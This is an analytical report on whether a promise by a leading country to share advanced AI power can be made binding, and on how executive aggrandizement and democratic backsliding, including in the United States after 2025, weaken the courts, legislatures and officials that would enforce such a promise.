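# Executive aggrandizement, democratic backsliding and the credibility of binding commitments on AI

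## What would make a promise to share AI power binding?

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on what this report calls a sharing promise. One country, in most versions the United States, would build a lead in AI and commit to sharing the technology's benefits or control with other countries, or at least to not using the lead against them. The promise matters most when the lead is decisive, meaning large enough for the leading country to impose its will on the others, because they could then do little to protect themselves if it broke its promise.

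A promise to share AI power is useful to its recipients only if it is credible, meaning that they believe it because breaking it would be impossible or would do the promiser more harm than good. One common reason to believe a democracy's promises is that its head of government does not govern alone. Courts, legislatures and independent agencies are checks, meaning institutions that can stop, delay, expose or punish what a president or prime minister does.

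A promise to share AI power may rest on courts and legislatures that are strong when a government makes it but weak by the time the government would like to break it. This can happen through democratic backsliding, in which those in government weaken the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. In the form called executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens checks step by step, usually by legal means and without a coup. The process is political and does not require machines to replace judges or officials.

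### Leading first, sharing later

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gave the strategy a concrete form. Its precedent was President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" address of December 1953, in which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about peaceful uses and global security. Under the plan, the United States and its democratic allies would make similar commitments about AI. Member states would regulate the most capable AI systems at home. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity, help adapting systems to local needs, or cash. All members would act together, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing, to keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

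The lead comes first because it provides the leverage. In 2024 the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips. States that joined would get access to the technology, but they would risk expulsion and the loss of their hardware if they broke the rules.

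Expulsion is a much weaker sanction against the United States, because the scheme runs on American chips and models and it is hard to see how the other members could expel the country that supplies them. O'Keefe concedes part of this, writing that the plan works best if private firms do most of the advanced development and members regulate them in good faith, and that governments may be far less willing to regulate their own AI projects. O'Keefe also suggests that allies might want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", without specifying them. O'Keefe discusses at most length the risk that a recipient defects and keeps shared chips or models, but a leading country that defected would keep nearly everything.

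Others put the same strategy in military terms. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the view that a coalition of democracies should be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and use the advantage to protect liberal democracy. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente", and argues that it is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests. Katzke and Futerman object that if rivals expect the project to leave them at another country's mercy, they have reason to attack its data centres before it succeeds. A believable promise to share power would remove some of that reason, so the leader has its own interest in binding itself.

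### Why the leader's word is doubtful

The difficulty of making promises to share power binding predates AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight, given that war destroys resources and some bargain would usually leave both sides better off. Part of the answer was the commitment problem. Suppose two states divide something of value every year, and one of them will soon be much stronger. The other would accept a deal in which the rising state kept taking only its present share. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and no outside authority exists to enforce the original terms. The declining state will have to give way, because fighting will by then be a worse option than it is today. Since it can foresee this, it may prefer to fight now.

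Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914. Its leaders feared an attack by Germany and Austria, and might have wished to promise that they would show restraint in the Balkans after their army had grown. Fearon remarks that such a deal would be "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Even if neither side is greedy or dishonest, and each fully understands the other's unchanging motives, the shift in power alone creates an incentive to break the deal. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligence and argues that such a race carries a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

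Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a rising state can credibly promise others no more than the total to be divided minus what it could secure by force, apart from anything it hands over before its power grows. If the total is worth 100, and a country could secure 50 by force today and 95 after gaining a decisive AI lead, then once it has the lead it could profitably break any earlier promise to leave the others more than 5. In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus the sum of what each side could get by fighting. Slow shifts therefore leave room for a deal, but large and rapid ones may not, and a decisive AI lead would by definition be a large shift.

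Reputation largely enforces ordinary agreements, because people who cheat lose future business. But it fails in the cases that matter here. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because the victim will not be there to retaliate. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989), a study of how the English state came to keep its word, describes a less extreme case. Medieval rulers generally repaid their debts so that they could borrow again, but several repudiated them once a second, larger source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and he no longer needed his old creditors. A country whose AI systems supplied its growth and security would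 have similarly little need of its partners.

### The institutional answer

Fearon and Powell mostly treat each state as a single actor, with no higher authority to enforce agreements between states. North and Weingast look inside the state and find a means of enforcement there.

Under the early Stuart kings, lending to the Crown was a poor investment. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. A year later he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They waited until 1628 for their money. Courts offered little help. The Crown dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616–17 and Chief Justice Crew in 1627 for ruling against it, and it could move disputes to its own court, the Star Chamber.

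The Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament's supporters removed James II, made it harder for a king to break his word. Parliament regained exclusive authority to raise new taxes and acquired the power to veto and audit spending. The Crown could no longer make law by proclamation. Judges now held office during good behaviour, so the king could not dismiss them for unwelcome rulings. The threat of removal backed these limits, and it was believable because Parliament's side had by then dethroned two kings. Lenders responded, and government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

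Under this theory, the legislature, courts and officials could each help hold a government to a promise to share AI power. The legislature controls spending and makes the law, so a president who wanted to divert computing capacity owed to other countries would need it to consent, or at least not object. Courts enforce existing law and can order the government to do what it requires. Officials carry out decisions, and may refuse an unlawful order or disclose a secret one. Disclosure matters because a court or legislature cannot act on a breach it never hears about. North and Weingast make a related point about administration when they observe that the destruction of the Crown's central administrative apparatus in 1641 left neither king nor Parliament with the machinery to encroach on people's rights.

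The English case is an imperfect guide. Parliament represented holders of wealth, the class from which the Crown borrowed, so the people operating the check stood to lose from a default, whereas foreign beneficiaries of an American promise do not elect members of Congress. The settlement also did more than raise the penalty for default. It removed much of the king's reason to default, because Parliament agreed to supply enough tax revenue to run the state and fight a war against France. Finally, the case covers one country in one period, and the main evidence is about borrowing. Whether domestic checks make governments keep promises to foreigners is a separate empirical question.

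### A simple model

The institutional theory reduces to an inequality. Let G be the gain that a leader expects from breaking the promise, p the chance that at least one check acts, and C the cost which that check then imposes. The promise holds if

G < p × C.

A promise to share AI power is binding only if the leader who decides whether to keep it would be penalized for breaking it. Damage to the country's reputation matters only to the extent that it affects that leader, for example through a lost election, a blocked programme or a prosecution.

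Suppose that three checks, the legislature, the courts and the civil service, each have an even chance of acting, independently of the others. All three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, so the chance that at least one acts, p, is 0.875, and the promise holds if C exceeds 1.14G. If each check's chance of acting falls to 0.2, p drops to 0.49 and C must exceed 2.05G. If one leader controls all three checks, so that they act or fail together, they provide no more protection than a single check. With a 0.2 chance of acting, p is then 0.2 and C must exceed 5G.

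The inequality applies to checks that only punish the leader. Some checks can also stop the act, and when one does, the leader loses C without gaining G. The leader then gains G only with probability 1 − p, so the condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × C. The table gives both versions.

| State of the three checks | p | C must exceed, if checks only punish | C must exceed, if checks also stop the act |
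|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.5 each | 0.875 | 1.14G | 0.14G |
| Independent, 0.2 each | 0.49 | 2.05G | 1.05G |
| Acting or failing together, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2G | 1G |
| Acting or failing together, 0.2 | 0.2 | 5G | 4G |

These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. Loss of independence does about as much damage as loss of strength. If a leader brings three fairly strong checks under common control without making any of them less likely to act, the required penalty rises from 1.14G to 2G, almost as much as if each check's probability of acting had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. Counting the institutions that still exist on paper would not detect this change.

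Executive aggrandizement lowers p by both routes. Besides dismissing judges, the later Stuart kings issued new charters to parliamentary boroughs to shut out the opposition, and only one of the 104 members those boroughs returned in the mid-1680s was a Whig. Courts and Parliament both survived, but they had become less likely to act against the king and more likely to fail for the same reason.

### When power or purpose changes

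So far we have treated G, C and the leader's aims as fixed between the promise and the temptation to break it, but with AI they would probably change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival, and identifies two difficulties.

One obstacle is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a government that has gained a decisive lead. If AI multiplies the size of the economy, losing many billions of dollars will be less of a deterrent, and foreign disapproval will matter less to a country that no longer depends on others. In one formal model, a government bent on domination keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination, and ordinary damage to its reputation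 probably doesn't come near that. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

In the terms used above, the lead raises the gain G but leaves the penalty C unchanged. Suppose the penalty is 6 and the gain is 4. If three independent checks each have a 0.5 chance of working, the expected penalty is 5.25, which exceeds the gain, so the promise holds. If the lead raises the gain tenfold to 40, even a certain penalty of 6 is too small to deter. Checks that also block the act can still make the promise hold, because the act then succeeds only one time in eight and the expected gain falls to 5, just below the expected penalty of 5.25. But the checks must be strong, independent and able to act in advance. If each has only a 0.2 chance of working, the expected gain far exceeds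 the expected penalty. The lead might also reduce p directly. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligent system would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, as well as over foreign states.

The type shift problem is that a government's aims can change. In game theory, a player's "type" is the set of characteristics that others cannot observe. Here it is how much the government wants to exploit its lead. Standard models hold type constant, but real governments change with elections and appointments, and the same people may want different things once great power is within reach. Patell and Guest derive a threshold for how much risk of such a change a rival can tolerate. The rival holds back only if d is no greater than W divided by V, where d is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive before the lead arrives, W is the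 rival's loss from a preventive war, and V is its loss if the leader dominates it. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance of change above 10 percent makes war the better choice for the rival.

However, the threshold applies only where the penalty would fail to restrain the government after it had changed. If p × C exceeds the gain that even an aggressive government sees in breaking the promise, a rival need not care who wins the next election. Aggrandizement does the most damage when it lowers the expected penalty below that gain. Suppose the penalty is still 6, and a restrained government sees a gain of 1 in breaking the promise while an aggressive one sees a gain of 4. With three independent checks that each have a 0.5 chance of triggering the penalty, the expected penalty is 5.25, which restrains both. If each chance falls to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 2.9, and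 if a single leader controls all three checks, it falls to 1.2. A restrained government would still keep the promise in either case, so an observer would see no change in its behavior. An aggressive government would break it, so whether the promise holds depends on which government is in office when the lead arrives.

Power shift and type shift would be problems even for a country with healthy institutions. Aggrandizement removes part of the protection against both, and may do so before any lead exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei supports arming democracies with AI against autocracies and sees no alternative. But he also warns that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government might get around the safeguards that keep its military and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He adds that some of those safeguards "are already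 gradually eroding in some democracies". Amodei is concerned with the safety of a democracy's own population, but foreign governments weighing a promise to share AI power would be relying on many of the same courts, legislators and officials. They have to judge what these will be like when the lead arrives, possibly under a leader who has not yet taken office.

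## How do elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power?

Unlike the Stuart kings, elected leaders can rarely dismiss a judge who rules against them. Those who want weaker courts or a more obedient legislature usually get them by passing laws, holding referendums and choosing appointees. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, called this executive aggrandizement and distinguished it from three more familiar threats to democracy. In a coup, soldiers or other state elites illegally remove the head of government. In an executive coup, the head of government stays in office and suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Election-day fraud falsifies the vote but leaves the constitution in place. All three had become rarer since the Cold War. Five executive coups took place in the 1990s, but only one democracy, Niger, had one between 2000 and 2013.

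Executive aggrandizement became more common. Each change comes through a vote or a freely elected official's legal decree, so the leader can claim the voters' authority for all of them.

Takeovers by sitting leaders now outnumber coups. In *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, Svolik (2017) counted 13 democratic breakdowns by military coup and 17 by executive takeover between 1973 and 1979. Between 2000 and 2009, there were 8 by coup and 25 by takeover. The count uses ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties. Any fall from either of its two upper grades counts as a breakdown, so some of these countries remained partly democratic.

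Turkey is one of Bermeo's main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the 2002 election and passed more than 500 laws in its first two years. In 2010 voters approved some two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, one of which allowed the president to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. But many of the new measures also reduced the influence of unelected military and civilian elites, so an observer could reasonably have thought they were making Turkey more democratic.

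### Three routes

How a leader goes about this depends largely on how many legislators the leader controls. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, compared fifteen countries and identified three routes to aggrandizement: legislative capture, plebiscitary override and executive power grabs. (They add elite collusion, in which rival politicians share out offices among themselves, but this need not strengthen the executive.)

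In legislative capture, the leader heads a disciplined majority party, and the legislature is the first check to fail. It still meets and opposition members keep their seats, but it no longer refuses the leader anything important. The courts often come next, because a large enough majority can choose the judges or change how they are chosen. Six of the fifteen countries followed this pattern: Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia and Turkey. Riedl and colleagues consider it especially hard to resist, partly because it is hard to recognise. The early steps may be changes to party bylaws or parliamentary procedure, or long bills that mix harmless reforms with damaging ones. Opponents who can still speak and vote in parliament also disagree about whether democracy is in danger.

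Plebiscitary override suits a popular leader who lacks a legislative majority. When Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela after the 1998 election, his party and its allies held about a third of the seats in the legislature. Rafael Correa won Ecuador's presidency in 2006 with no seats at all. Both asked voters to approve a special assembly to write a new constitution. Neither country's constitution provided for this, so the plan needed the Supreme Court's permission. Both courts allowed it, and the legislatures lost power soon afterwards. In Ecuador, as Bermeo recounts, 82 percent of voters endorsed the assembly, which then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over lawmaking. By 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats in the new legislature.

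A leader with neither a majority nor enough support to win a referendum may resort to a power grab. In Tunisia in 2021, President Kais Saied began by dismissing the prime minister and closing parliament. Judges ruled against him, but he ignored them, and the army sided with him. Power grabs can also be gradual. Leaders then tend to target independent agencies and the civil service early, by appointing loyalists and making wider use of decrees. Jair Bolsonaro tried this in Brazil, putting military officers into civilian posts and bypassing Congress. But he did not control judicial appointments or the election authorities, which are part of the judiciary, and he lost the 2022 election.

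The routes often overlap. Chávez moved on to legislative capture as soon as new elections gave him a majority, and Hungary's leaders obtained decree powers although they already dominated parliament. Riedl and colleagues treat a power grab as a sign that the leader lacks control of the legislature. Their account does not fit the United States in 2025, where the president relied heavily on executive orders while his party held both houses of Congress. Riedl and colleagues also chose their fifteen countries to illustrate different paths, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common each route is worldwide.

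Legislative capture is the most worrying of the three for a country relying on a promise to share AI power. Once one party controls the legislature, the appointment of judges and the senior civil service, the checks fail together, as in the earlier example of three checks under common control.

### Hungary and Poland

Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, trace backsliding to three causes: polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and abuses of power in steps small enough to divide and disorient the opposition. Their sixteen cases, from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States, all involve backsliding, so they can show how the causes operate but not how many countries with the same conditions avoided it.

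Hungary and Poland are a good test of how much control of the legislature matters, because their ruling parties had similar aims but majorities of very different sizes.

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small ally won about 53 percent of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to amend the constitution on their own. The Constitutional Court was an early target. In July parliament changed the nomination procedure so that the governing parties could pick new judges alone. In November, after the court had struck down a retroactive tax, parliament took away its power to review most tax and budget laws. In 2011 it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. A new constitution, passed with only the governing parties' votes, took effect in January 2012. So did a cut in the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200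 of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the cut unlawful that November, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. In March 2013 parliament barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

Fidesz took longer to gain control of the media. It created a new regulator in 2010, and the governing parties chose all of its members for nine-year terms. Private outlets changed owners over the following years, and in November 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government exempted the deal from competition review.

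Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) admired the Hungarian example, and its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, said in 2011 that there would one day be a Budapest in Warsaw. In October 2015 PiS won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house with less than 38 percent of the vote, and President Andrzej Duda came from the same party. PiS could pass ordinary laws, but it was far short of the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution. The constitution therefore stayed in force, and the conflict was over which judges would interpret it.

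Shortly before the election, the previous parliament had chosen five judges for the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that were not yet vacant. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. On 2 December the new majority elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected. Parliament then passed a law requiring 13 of the 15 judges to sit on important cases and two-thirds of them to agree. When the Tribunal struck down the law in March 2016, the government refused to publish the judgment. The stand-off ended in December 2016, when the term of the Tribunal's president expired and Duda appointed a judge elected by PiS to replace him.

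PiS had less success with the other courts. In July 2017, after large protests, Duda vetoed two of three bills on the judiciary. That December he signed revised versions, which let parliament choose the judges who sit on the council that nominates other judges, and lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65. In October 2018 the EU's court ordered Poland to suspend the retirements, and the judges went back to work.

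Fidesz's larger majority let it move faster and also change the constitution to fit its plans, so most of its steps were lawful under Hungarian law when it took them. PiS, with its smaller majority, had to defy plainly binding rulings, and it did so publicly, which gave protesters, judges and EU institutions a chance to respond each time. Two cases are not enough to isolate the effect of the majority's size, because Poland also had larger protests and the EU's court intervened there before the retirements became permanent.

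### Why voters tolerate it

Fidesz and PiS both faced regular elections, and in surveys in most democracies, people say they value democracy. Svolik uses a model of an election between an incumbent and a challenger to explain why such people might still re-elect a leader who undermines democracy.

Voters and candidates have positions on a line running from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right. Suppose that the incumbent stands at 0.25 and the challenger at −0.25. A voter at position x receives

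−(x − 0.25)² − γμ² if the incumbent wins, and

−(x + 0.25)² if the challenger wins.

The squared terms measure how far each candidate's policy is from what the voter wants. The incumbent gains an extra share μ of the vote by manipulating the election, and γ measures how strongly voters dislike manipulation. Every voter has the same γ, so the result does not depend on differences in how much voters care about democracy.

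A voter at 0.4 loses 0.02 on policy if the incumbent wins and 0.42 if the challenger wins, which gives the incumbent an advantage of 0.40. If γ is 10, the highest value Svolik illustrates, the voter loses 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, from manipulation of 0.1 and stays loyal. Manipulation of 0.3 raises that loss to 0.9, and the voter switches to the challenger. A moderate at 0.05 gains only 0.05 from the incumbent's policies and would already switch at manipulation of 0.1.

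Moderates are therefore the voters who punish manipulation, and a polarized country has few of them. The incumbent's best choice of μ is 0.025, or an extra 2.5 percentage points, if voters are spread evenly along the line. It rises to 0.125, five times as much, if 80 percent of voters are at the two ends.

Svolik also tested the idea in a nationally representative 2016 survey that asked Venezuelans to choose between hypothetical candidates. Some candidates proposed keeping the heavily partisan Supreme Court and electoral commission, and others proposed making them impartial. Candidates who proposed keeping them lost the support of moderates across as much as half the ideological distance between Chávez and the opposition leader Henrique Capriles. But so few Venezuelans held views in that range that such a candidate's vote share might fall by only 20 percent.

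Survey choices have no real consequences for respondents, and real supporters also hear their leader's justifications, so the experiment may understate how much people will accept. The theory is also less well supported for courts and legislatures than for elections. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reviews the formal models and finds that polarization encourages electoral manipulation but has no consistent effect on attempts to expand a leader's powers. In a model by Grillo and Prato, for instance, a leader can alarm voters by attacking a check, then win them over by using the new power less harshly than they had feared. This works poorly in a polarized country, where people vote mostly on policy and relief changes few votes.

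### Why small steps work

Now suppose the incumbent wants a total manipulation of 0.3, which the voter at 0.4 would reject if it came all at once. The incumbent instead takes three steps of 0.1, with an election after each. At each election, the incumbent's policies are still worth 0.40 to this voter.

| Step | Total so far | Cost if the voter judges only the new step | Cost if the voter judges the total |
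|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A voter who considers only the latest step never has reason to switch, while one who adds up all the steps so far is indifferent at step 2 and should switch at step 3. Svolik's model covers a single election, so this extension assumes that voters come to accept each change as normal and measure the next one from there.

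Even a voter who keeps count may have reason to wait, because the leader's intentions are unclear. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg in which the incumbent may be an ideologue, who wants more power only in order to change policy, or a "closet autocrat", who wants power for its own sake. Both propose the same reforms at first. If the voter wants an amount b of policy change and sees a chance α that the incumbent is an autocrat, then with the payoffs in the review, the voter accepts any reform up to 2b / (1 + α). When b is 0.3 and α is 10 percent, the limit is about 0.55. When α is 90 percent, it is still 0.32. So even a voter who is nearly sure that the leader is an autocrat will accept a fairly large reform to get the policy that comes with it.

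Waiting is dangerous because the leader may be getting harder to remove. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) models how steps that people fail to resist in time can add up to a catastrophe. In the model, each act of subversion makes the incumbent harder to vote out. A popular incumbent builds up this advantage with the consent of voters, who see little need for a replacement. A very unpopular incumbent subverts democracy even without their consent, having no other way to stay in office.

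One experiment suggests that the order of undemocratic steps affects how soon voters would remove a leader. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, asked 4,234 Americans in January 2024 to imagine a state governor who shared their party and policy views. Respondents read about six actions, set three months apart, and said after each one whether they would vote to remove the governor. For some, all six actions were undemocratic and grew steadily worse, from barring election officials from accepting certain outside funds to abolishing the bipartisan election commission. Others read the same list in reverse. Respondents removed the governor later when the actions grew worse than when they grew milder. A mixed order delayed removal about as much as a worsening one.

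But most respondents eventually voted for removal, a more hopeful result than Svolik's. This may be partly because a vote on removal does not name a replacement, whereas the voters in Svolik's model stay loyal because they dislike the challenger. Yeung's governor also never changed the rules for removal votes, so respondents lost nothing by waiting until the fifth or sixth action. A real leader would have had more than a year to change those rules.

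Judges can give way gradually too, even when nobody has packed the court. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models an executive who repeatedly claims more authority and a court that upholds or rejects each claim. The court prefers to limit the executive's authority on constitutional grounds, but accepts that emergencies such as wars and deep recessions call for more of it. Any claim the court upholds becomes a permanent precedent. If it rejects a claim, the executive's authority stays at its existing level for good.

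In the model, the court yields because it can stop the executive permanently, even though that power looks like a strong deterrent. A rejection would leave every later government without powers it might need in a crisis, so the court allows slightly more authority than it would like. The same reasoning then applies at the new, higher level of authority. In every equilibrium the executive ends up with all the authority in dispute, as long as there is at least a very small chance of an extreme emergency.

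Real courts can reject one claim and still accept a later one, and they sometimes overturn their own precedents. Howell and colleagues report that executive authority keeps growing in their model under a different rule of precedent and when executives face competitive elections. But the model leaves out the legislature and public opinion, and it assumes the executive always obeys the court. It is most useful as a warning that a court free of political control may still become less likely, year by year, to stop a president who cites an emergency.

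### What other governments can see

Statistical work from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, suggests that the checks a foreign partner would rely on are among the first to weaken. V-Dem scores the world's political systems, largely from expert ratings, and defines an autocratization episode as a continuous period in which a country's democracy score falls substantially. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022) compared 31 indicators in pairs across all 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 to find the usual order of decline. Constraints from other parts of the state, such as courts and legislatures, weakened first, followed by those from the media and civil society, and then elections.

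The order in which leaders weaken checks was clearer in recent decades and in countries with less experience of democracy, so it may be a weaker guide to an old democracy such as the United States. Knowing which check was weakened first also doesn't tell us how an episode will end. Leaders in both Hungary and Poland weakened the constitutional court early, but Poland's PiS party never gained the control it wanted over the rest of the judiciary.

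If the usual order holds, a foreign government that judges its partner by the fairness of its elections will notice the problem late. In Turkey, the opposition won important local elections in 2019 and 2024, years after the changes to the courts. Those results showed that voters could still punish the government, but not that a judge would rule against it. A promise to share AI power depends on both voters and judges, and if the government breaks it between elections, it depends especially on the courts and the legislature.

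Legality is an equally poor guide. Poland's refusal to publish a judgment in 2016 was a clear signal a partner could have acted on. Hungary gave few such signals because its government had the votes to change the rules first. Riedl and colleagues note that backsliding becomes easier to see once new laws openly suppress rights, hide corruption or give the leader immunity, but several checks may already have failed by then. Reacting to every court reform would also be a mistake, because governments with no wish to escape control reorganise courts too, and a partner that withdrew each time would abandon agreements that were still sound.

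An outside government faces the same choice as the voter in the table. Each new law may look tolerable compared with the previous year's position, and no single event may show that a check has gone. It is more useful to compare the current position with the one on the day the promise was made. The outside government could record how many judges, committee chairs and agency heads the leader could not remove or replace at that time, and count them again every year.

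## How have Congress and the civil service checked the president since 2025?

Donald Trump began his second term as US president in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers of Congress. For most of the next two years Congress rarely constrained him, and he removed many of the officials who oversaw the executive branch from inside. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers, and they take control in January 2027. A foreign government judging an American promise therefore needs to know which checks were only inactive while one party held both branches, and which the election cannot restore.

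### What V-Dem measured

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the US score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, its lowest level since 1965. The score dropped by 0.18 in 2025 alone.

| Score | Earlier value | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
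| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.79 (2023) | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Executive oversight (0 to 4) | 3.2 (2023) | 1.4 |
| Legislature investigates in practice (0 to 4) | 3.7 (2023) | 2.3 |

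The score for legislative constraints fell 29 percent in a single year, which Nord and colleagues round to a third. The score for judicial constraints fell much less.

Typically five or more experts rate each item, and V-Dem combines their ratings into a best estimate with a range around it. The V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset* gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 index. The whole range is far below the 2024 score of 0.75. V-Dem holds 25,464 yearly scores for all countries since 1789, and only 36 of them show a larger one-year drop.

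The experts rate election items only in election years, so the 2025 figures reuse their ratings of the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. This limited how far the index could fall. The steady election scores for 2025 are therefore not evidence of how elections fared that year.

The steepest fall in the table is in "executive oversight", which according to the Steering Committee concerns bodies other than the legislature, although Nord and colleagues treat it as a measure of Congress. It measures, in effect, whether an auditor, prosecutor or similar watchdog would investigate wrongdoing by the government. The item on whether the legislature itself investigates fell less, from 3.7 to 2.3. V-Dem counts both items towards legislative constraints, so part of the apparent collapse of Congress reflects the decline of these watchdogs. A new majority in Congress can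 start investigations in its first week but cannot appoint an inspector general.

The headline index is also a blunt guide to the state of the checks. V-Dem calculates it as

0.25 × E + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E × L,

where E is a separate index of electoral democracy raised to the power 1.585, and L is the average of the scores for legislative constraints, judicial constraints and civil rights. The US electoral index for 2025 was 0.74, which makes E about 0.62. L is the average of 0.61, 0.84 and 0.82, or 0.76. The formula then gives 0.58, within rounding of the published 0.57. If legislative constraints went all the way back to 0.86 and nothing else changed, the result would be 0.63. The decline of Congress and the watchdogs therefore explains only about 0.05 of the 0.22 that the index lost after 2023. Much of the rest reflects freedom of expression, which counts towards the electoral index. A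 country relying on an American promise should look at the separate scores for constraints, because the index could recover while those stayed low, or stay low while they recovered.

### Control of money

Congress decides what the government may spend. Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. After President Nixon withheld large sums in the early 1970s, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not agree in that time, the president must release the money.

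The law has a weak point, because much of the money expires when the fiscal year ends on 30 September. A president who sends the request in late August or September can withhold the funds until they lapse, without a vote in Congress. In 2025 Trump used this tactic, called a pocket rescission, to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. No president had tried it for nearly 50 years (Freking 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

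Groups that stood to receive the aid sued, but the Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the court said in a brief order that the administration had "made a sufficient showing" that the 1974 law did not allow the lawsuit, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The justices added that the order was not a final ruling on the merits.

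Both reasons weaken a promise to share AI power. If the intended recipients of the money cannot sue, enforcement falls to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. And if courts give special weight to the president's freedom in foreign affairs, money for other countries has less protection than money for Americans.

In September 2026 Trump tried the same method on domestic spending. With five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the election, he announced that he would cancel $810 million for health, education and other programmes. The GAO told Congress that this was illegal because the law requires a president to make the money available unless Congress votes to cancel it. The White House argued that the law does not expressly forbid the practice, and its budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed the GAO as partisan. Roll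 Call observed that the GAO's opinion was unlikely to change anything unless the office went to court.

Some Republicans objected, including Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee. Senate Republican leader John Thune agreed with some of the cuts but questioned the procedure and expected the courts to make the final decision. The courts may not be well placed to do so. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes a body of law that permits very broad delegations to the executive and is often exempt from judicial review.

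The sums are well under 1 percent of what Congress appropriates in a year. The precedent matters more, because it weakens Congress's power to make a president spend money, though Congress can still refuse to fund what a president wants to do. Sharing AI's benefits would depend mostly on the power to compel spending, because subsidised access and computing capacity for other countries would need new money every year, and a president could break the promise just by letting the money lapse.

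### The war with Iran

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 without a vote in Congress. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities has 60 days to obtain Congress's approval or begin to withdraw them. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal through a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass but which does not need the president's signature.

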